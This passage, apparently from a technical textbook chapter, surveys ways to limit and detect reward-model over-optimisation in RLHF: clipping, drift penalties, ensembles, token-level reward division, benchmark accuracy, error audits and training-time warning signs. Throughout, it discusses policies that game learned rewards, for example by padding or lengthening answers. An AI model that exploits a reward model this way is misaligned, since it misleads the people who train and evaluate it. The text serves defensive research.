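A refitted reward model may also have a different zero point and scale. For language models, a new zero point rarely matters, although a critic takes time to adjust to it. Gao and colleagues shifted their scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, but they did this only after training, to make the curves comparable.

The scale of the reward model's scores matters when there is a drift penalty. If a new reward model's scores are spread twice as widely as the old one's, the penalty is effectively half as strong. A designer can prevent this by scoring a fixed set of responses with both models and rescaling the new scores to match the old. Using a running estimate of the scale would instead make the training target shift, much as the distributional reward critic's 20-round reward range does.

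*Clipping* caps the inferred reward at $c$. Adding a lower limit makes the reward bounded, so it cannot have heavy tails, which is why Kwa and colleagues recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward. The bound must apply to each response's reward and not only to the average, because a few extreme responses can still produce a high average with almost no divergence.

Clipping biases the reward at the top of the range. If the best answer scores 5, a good one scores 3 and $c$ is 3, both receive a reward of 3, so training does not favor the best one. A smooth curve such as $\sigma(\hat r)$ keeps the order but compresses the differences, so scores of 5 and 10 become 0.993 and 0.99995. Neither method corrects errors within the range, such as a padded answer that scores 2.5 when it should score 1.

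GRPO changes the effect of both clipping and the sigmoid. It standardises rewards within each group, which already limits outliers, because no response in a group of 16 can have an advantage above about 3.9. But if one response scores a million and the other 15 score between 0 and 3, all 15 get an advantage of about −0.26, and the policy learns almost nothing from the differences between them. Clipping the rewards before standardising them avoids this. If every response in a group is near the upper end of the sigmoid, GRPO enlarges the tiny differences that remain.

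### The drift penalty and early stopping

The drift penalty limits over-optimisation, but it also limits good changes. By the formula behind DPO, overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored one by $e^{0.5/\beta}$ in the policy that maximises the penalised reward, where $\beta$ is the penalty strength. The factor is 2.7 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 148 for $\beta = 0.1$. A stronger penalty reduces the effect of the error, but it reduces the effect of a genuine improvement of 0.5 by the same amount.

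In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, the penalty worked no better than early stopping. At a given divergence from the initial policy, the true reward was the same whatever the penalty strength. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty strength of ordinary PPO. This improved the true reward, but their refitting method did better.

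Moving the reference to the current policy lets the policy keep changing, but its total drift no longer has a fixed limit. If the refitted reward model still overrates padding, each new stage starts from a policy that already pads more and lets it pad even more.

Stopping early requires no extra computation and adds no bias to the gradient, but the inferred reward is still rising when the true reward peaks. The designer therefore needs another signal to find the peak, such as human ratings of recent responses. A single stopping time also applies to every prompt, so training may already have over-optimised answers to simple questions while answers to hard questions are still improving.

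### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An *ensemble* is several reward models trained separately for the same task. If they make different mistakes, their disagreement can reveal an overrated response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In this example, three models score three responses, and the multiple is 0.5:

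| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Overrated by two models | 4.5, 4.4, 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Overrated by all three | 4.5, 4.4, 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Both pessimistic rules reject the second response, which the mean prefers to the good answer. No rule rejects the third, because the models agree.

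In the 2023 experiments, ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. With best-of-N, the two pessimistic rules prevented over-optimisation, but taking the mean did not when 25% of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation, but stopped it completely only when combined with a small drift penalty.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested how much the reward models in an ensemble need to differ. Ensembles of separately pretrained models helped more than ensembles whose models shared a pretrained network and differed only in their fine-tuning seed, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking.

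Shared errors also limit how much adding members helps. If each member's error has variance 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of three members has an error variance of 0.67. With ten members it is 0.55, and it never falls below 0.5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that only some shared errors matter. If all members overrate every response to a prompt by the same amount, the choice among those responses stays the same, but if they all overrate long responses, the policy can exploit the error regardless of the number of members.

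An ensemble of three reward models requires keeping all three in memory and running each on every response. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced the separate models with three output layers on one network, which reached a similar true reward. The comparison used a single family of small models. Output layers on one network all miss any feature that the network doesn't represent, so this design could be a poor choice when shared errors are the main danger.

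Pessimism biases the reward against unfamiliar responses, including good ones, so it can slow learning where the policy most needs to explore. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a lower confidence bound on the reward to choose among N responses. It proves that the resulting loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ comparisons, so halving the loss takes four times as much data. Such a bound accounts for uncertainty from limited data, but not for a mistake that the raters share.

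*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing multiple reward models with one that outputs a distribution of rewards, and derives a single reward from that distribution. This method still requires the distribution to widen on unfamiliar responses.

### Dividing the reward among tokens

Even an accurate score for a whole response does not show which tokens deserve the credit, so some methods divide the reward among tokens. This can amplify errors in the score. Suppose a response has 100 tokens whose gradients are independent and equally large. If an error in the score affects all of them equally, its squared effect on the gradient is 100 units. If the method concentrates the same total weight on 10 tokens, each gets 10 times the weight, and the squared effect is 10 × 10² = 1,000 units. The typical gradient error is then about 3.2 times as large.

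Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, propose dividing the reward among sentences first:

1. Delete a word from one sentence, score the altered response again, and repeat with up to three words per sentence.
2. Estimate each sentence's influence from the changes in score, and give each sentence a share of the reward.
3. Use a small network to divide each sentence's share among its tokens.
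4. Multiply the response's advantage by each token's share relative to the average, with a limit on how far this can change it.

They trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO and compared the full method with ordinary training, a version that stops at sentences and one that only weights tokens. The table gives the average change in PPO's objective from one checkpoint to the next, with the reported spread over three seeds, and the average KL divergence. The early phase is the first 1,000 steps and the late phase is steps 5,000 to 6,000:

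| Method | Objective change, early | Objective change, late | Divergence, early | Divergence, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.0113 ± 0.0337 | 0.0111 ± 0.0256 | 0.0041 | 0.0052 |
| Sentences only | 0.0013 ± 0.0220 | 0.0087 ± 0.0213 | 0.0037 | 0.0062 |
| Tokens only | 0.0062 ± 0.0234 | 0.0095 ± 0.0170 | 0.0046 | 0.0090 |
| S2T-RLHF | 0.0010 ± 0.0130 | 0.0072 ± 0.0136 | 0.0042 | 0.0084 |

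On average, the full method had the steadiest objective, and token weighting alone was also steadier than ordinary PPO. But every spread is larger than its mean, so these differences could easily be chance. These figures are not evidence that fine division destabilises training at the normal learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. The training curves for inferred reward and divergence ended in the same order, with the full method highest, then tokens only, sentences only and ordinary PPO.

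The evidence against dividing the reward finely among tokens comes from tests with higher learning rates. At $10^{-5}$, token weighting alone drifted fastest from the reference policy and had more variable rewards. In one illustrative run at that rate, two earlier methods that divide the reward among tokens, ABC and SCAR, collapsed: their training reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, and ABC's divergence began to spike at about step 450. S2T-RLHF avoided both problems. However, ordinary PPO and the sentence-only version generally drifted least in the early-training tests at the same rate, so leaving the reward undivided or lowering the learning rate may be enough to prevent collapse.

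GPT-4o-mini, as judge, preferred S2T-RLHF's responses in 53% of comparisons and ordinary PPO's in 36.5%. Each step took 21.2 seconds with S2T-RLHF and 11.7 with ordinary PPO, mainly because S2T-RLHF has to score many altered responses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a reward cannot correct it. If the reward model overrates a padded answer, the method divides the excess reward among that answer's sentences and tokens.

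## Testing a reward model before and during training

The easiest tests of a reward model use data the designer already has, while the most informative ones need new human labels or a trained policy. Running the easy tests first removes the worst candidates before the designer collects labels or trains a policy for them.

### Held-out error and ranking accuracy

For a reward model fitted to numerical readings, the first test is its mean squared error on readings left out of training. These readings are noisy too, so even a perfect model would have some error. If the noise is independent with a variance of 1 and the held-out error is 1.04, the model's own squared error is 0.04. The designer should hold out whole episodes rather than single steps, because neighbouring steps are so alike that a model can predict a held-out step well by memorising the ones next to it. The test cannot detect a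 sensor that always reads high on gravel, since the held-out readings have the same bias.

The standard test for a reward model trained on comparisons is ranking accuracy. Each test example contains a preferred response and one or more rejected ones, and the model passes if it scores the preferred response highest. A model that guesses at random passes 50% of the time with one rejected response and 25% with three.

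*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most with three rejected responses each. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. The best reward model tested averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, so a designer should check the scores for the skills the policy will need.

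### Why accuracy predicts results poorly

Malik and colleagues tested how well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance in best-of-N sampling and in PPO. For best-of-N, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses per prompt, and the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. For PPO, they trained a policy with each of 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave similarly good ones. Best-of-N resembles the benchmark's task of picking the best response from a fixed set, whereas in PPO the responses change during training and many other things affect the result.

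How much a reward model improves a policy depends partly on the match between the two. Some reward models with top benchmark scores barely improved a policy from a different model lineage. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

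The test responses may also be too easy to tell apart. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined a mathematics test whose correct solutions came from people and whose wrong ones came from a language model. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while solutions that a language model had rewritten step by step averaged 407. A reward model could score well partly by detecting length or style. Results on this test explained only about 3% of the variation in how badly 14 reward models were over-optimised. A test with three correct and three wrong solutions per problem, drawn from many language models, explained 94%. A separate study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), also found only a weak positive link between accuracy and policy performance. Its presentation slides recommend using a fixed labelling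 budget for more responses per prompt rather than more prompts.

An average score can hide a weakness that the policy will exploit. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to label training data for DPO and collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting policies. Accuracy on human preferences best predicted the votes, and a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted them better than its average accuracy. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. The paper's new tests reached a correlation of 0.77 with the votes, but with only nine reward models, this is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Unlike PPO, DPO does not sample new responses during training, so the result may not carry over to PPO.

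Test accuracy can also fail to predict how useful a reward model is when the model scores the steps of a solution. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that Skywork-PRM-7B was only moderately accurate on a test of finding mistakes, yet ranked first in four of six tasks that used it to guide a language model.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Ranking accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some reward errors hardly affect the policy gradient. Shang and colleagues proposed *harm-aware accuracy*, which forgives a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. With $y^+$ as the preferred response and $y_k^-$ as the rejected ones, the reward model passes an example if

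$$\max_k \hat r(x,y_k^-) < \max\{\hat r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\},$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average inferred reward of responses that the initial policy writes to prompt $x$. If this average is 0.5, three examples come out as follows:

| Score of preferred response | Score of rejected response | Ranking accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Fail | Pass |
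| 0.2 | 0.9 | Fail | Fail |

In the second row, training makes both responses less likely, so their order matters little. The exception is when the preferred response is the best one available, because training then moves the policy away from it and the result still counts as a pass. The measure also becomes useless if the test responses are much worse than the policy's own, because every rejected response then scores below the average and every reward model gets close to 100%.

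Shang and colleagues tested the measure on their experiment with four language models and 13 reward models, in which ArmoRM stood in for the true reward. They had used RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback and run every combination three times. They then checked whether the most accurate reward models produced the largest gains in true reward.

Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated more strongly with these gains than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also typically produced a gain closer to the largest available than choosing by ordinary accuracy did. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help. Harm-aware accuracy kept its advantage with a different dataset, a different stand-in for the true reward, and a GPT model as judge.

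The correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.8. The low values are still discouraging, because Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training, which should have made prediction easier.

Kim and colleagues predicted PPO results better in mathematics, where their best test designs explained over 83% of the variation. This may be because mathematics has clear right answers, and their reward models may also have differed more in quality. For responses tailored to individual users, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports a higher correlation with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve. A test built for one subject may therefore predict results better than a general benchmark.

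### Auditing the error rates

The next test requires people to check a sample of the initial policy's responses. Suppose they check 200 and judge 80 to be good and 120 bad. The designer turns the reward model's scores into accept or reject with a threshold. The model rejects 16 of the good responses and accepts 18 of the bad ones:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FNR | 16/80 = 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
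| FPR | 18/120 = 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| $J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$ | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.76 |

An error rate $q$ estimated from $n$ responses has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, which is 0.045 for the FNR and 0.033 for the FPR. The standard error of $J$ is $\sqrt{0.045^2 + 0.033^2} \approx 0.055$, and each interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of its estimate. Halving the width of the intervals would take 800 responses.

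If training uses the accept-or-reject decision as a reward of 1 or 0, the average reward difference between good and bad responses is about 65% of the true difference. The surrogate reward would correct for this by multiplying reward differences by $1/0.65 \approx 1.5$, but the right factor could be from 1.3 to 1.8. On prompts where only 5% of the policy's responses are good, GRPO's gradient shrinks to about 37% of its size under the true reward, and 78% of the accepted responses are bad.

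These averages can hide a subject on which the reward model fails. Suppose 30 of the 200 responses are about geometry, and the model accepts 4 of the 10 good ones and 9 of the 20 bad ones. For geometry, $J$ is −0.05, with an interval of roughly −0.42 to 0.32. The reward might train the policy in the wrong direction or be moderately useful, so the designer should label more geometry responses before training on the subject.

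*SeekJudge* (2026), which scores agents that operate computers, uses the threshold that maximises $J$ on its labelled data. A designer who does this should estimate $J$ on different responses, because the threshold will partly fit chance features of the sample. If training uses the continuous score instead, $J$ describes only how well the score separates good responses from bad ones at one threshold.

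A random sample will often miss rare errors. If 1% of responses contain a trigger that the reward model overrates, a random sample of 200 responses has a 13% chance of missing it entirely, and the policy may still learn to use it. The audit should therefore include a second sample, taken from the highest-scoring of many responses to each prompt. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), a robotics paper, similarly evaluates its predicted rewards on a high-scoring subset as well as on all the top proposals.

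Best-of-N sampling can test how susceptible a reward model is to over-optimisation without training a policy. Kim and colleagues drew 1,024 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems and plotted the reward model's score and the true reward for the top-scoring response as the number of candidates grew. They measured over-optimisation as the area between the two curves, divided by the area under the true-reward curve. This measure explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results, but computing it takes over 500,000 scores per reward model. Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark solely to predict this measure, because the designs that predicted it best were not the best at predicting PPO results.

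### The spread of scores on the policy's own responses

A reward model that passes the audit can still give the policy too little to learn from. Razin and colleagues' theory suggests checking for this by sampling several responses per prompt from the initial policy, scoring them, and calculating the variance within each prompt. To compare candidate reward models, the designer must first put their scores on a common scale, because doubling every score quadruples the variance.

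Reward variance across the whole dataset is misleading. If four responses to one prompt all score 0.2 and four responses to another all score 0.9, the overall variance is large, but RLOO and GRPO get no gradient from either prompt.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge with 8 billion parameters that was highly accurate on a fixed test set but gave nearly identical rewards to all four responses in every group examined. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters varied its rewards more, and training with it produced the best policy in the comparison. The researchers examined only eight groups per judge, all from step 800 of training, so the results don't show how common it is for an accurate judge to give such uniform rewards.

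No study gives a minimum acceptable variance, so measuring it is mainly useful for comparing candidate reward models. Errors can also produce a high variance, so the designer should check how often the model scores the good audited responses above the bad ones.

### Distances between reward functions

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a trial policy on it, but this takes a lot of computation and can miss errors. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three places, which the user ranks A, B, C from best to worst. A reward model that ranks them A, C, B sends the agent to A, so the trial looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice, instead of B.

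They proposed comparing the reward functions themselves. Their distance, *EPIC*, ignores the changes to a reward that leave the optimal policy the same, namely shaping terms, constants and positive rescaling. It has two steps:

1. Remove any shaping by replacing each reward function with

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn independently at random.

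2. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between $C(\hat r)$ and $C(r)$ over a set of test transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

Adding a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to $r$ changes the average over random transitions by the opposite amount, so $C(r)$ stays the same.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2. The table gives each reward's distance from the true one, using transitions from a random policy or from a mixture of random and expert behaviour:

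| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, mixture | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward readings | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| From demonstrations, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| From demonstrations, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distances rank the four learned rewards in the right order. Gleave and colleagues designed another reward, Mirage, to fool the test. It equals the true reward except near a false goal behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. The random policy hardly ever reaches the false goal, so Mirage appears to be the best reward when the test uses that policy's transitions. Only transitions from the mixture reveal the error. A distance, like an accuracy score, measures errors only on the transitions in the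 test data.

EPIC also pairs states with next states that can't follow them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be badly wrong on such transitions and proposes a distance that uses the environment's dynamics.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise EPIC for a different reason. A small EPIC distance limits the policy's regret relative to the size of the rewards, not relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is what matters in practice. Their own distances limit regret relative to that gap. One version first replaces each reward with

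$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[r(s,a,S') + \gamma V(S') - V(s)\big],$$

which is the advantage under some fixed policy, and then compares the rescaled advantages. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a continuous robot task, it ranked four rewards in the expected order, but sampling noise gave a reward that was equivalent to the true one an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0. Skalse and colleagues' distances are therefore safer for ranking reward models than for deciding whether one is good enough.

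All of these distances need the true reward or a trusted substitute, which limits them mostly to simulators and benchmarks. When a language model's whole response counts as one action, the equivalent test is to subtract each prompt's average from both the inferred rewards and a set of independent ratings, then calculate the correlation between the two.

### Signals to watch during training

The most useful check is to plot the learned reward against an independent score of the same responses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls the gap between them the degree of over-optimisation. The independent score can come from people or from a second reward model that the policy does not train on. Running a second model at every checkpoint takes little compute, but if it was trained on data similar to the first model's, it may overrate the same responses.

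Human comparisons avoid that problem but need large samples. Suppose the policy beats its initial version in 58% of 200 comparisons at one checkpoint and in 52% of another 200 at a later one. The 6-point drop has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Where correct answers are known, the designer can also check calibration. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* compared its judge's probabilities with the share of correct answers on all 25,600 responses from a training run. The average gap was 0.074, versus 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same language model. The researchers had calibrated both judges only once, on answers from four other language models, yet the first judge stayed fairly well calibrated as the policy changed.

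Response length is easy to track, and *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) lists growing length among the most common forms of reward hacking. But growing length alone is weak evidence of reward hacking. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, responses grew longer with no rise in reward and no sign of over-optimisation.

Plotting the policy's divergence from the reference model is also useful, although no single value indicates a problem for every algorithm and reward model. Practitioners track *entropy* too, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A sharp fall suggests the policy has settled on one kind of response, but entropy also falls when a policy becomes justifiably confident.

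Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can also warn of over-optimisation, but this is a rule of thumb, because the ensemble experiments mainly used disagreement to lower the reward. The policy's internal states might provide another warning. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that they differed clearly between over-optimised and normal responses, but it compared only eight of each.

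| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward rises while the independent score stalls or falls | Over-optimisation | Have people compare recent responses with earlier ones | Measured in studies |
| Responses grow longer without a better independent score | The reward model overrates length | Score long and short responses of equal quality | Measured in studies |
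| Nearly equal scores within most groups | The reward model no longer separates the responses, or they are equally good | Label a few groups by hand | Measured in studies |
| Divergence jumps within a few updates | The learning rate is too high, or the policy has found a trigger | Read the highest-scoring responses | Rule of thumb |
| Entropy falls sharply | The policy has settled on one kind of response | Compare several responses to the same prompt | Rule of thumb |
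| Ensemble members disagree more than before | The responses no longer resemble the training data | Label the responses with the most disagreement | Rule of thumb |

These signals usually come from the training prompts, so they can miss failures that appear only on other prompts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises testing the finished system with fresh human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests.
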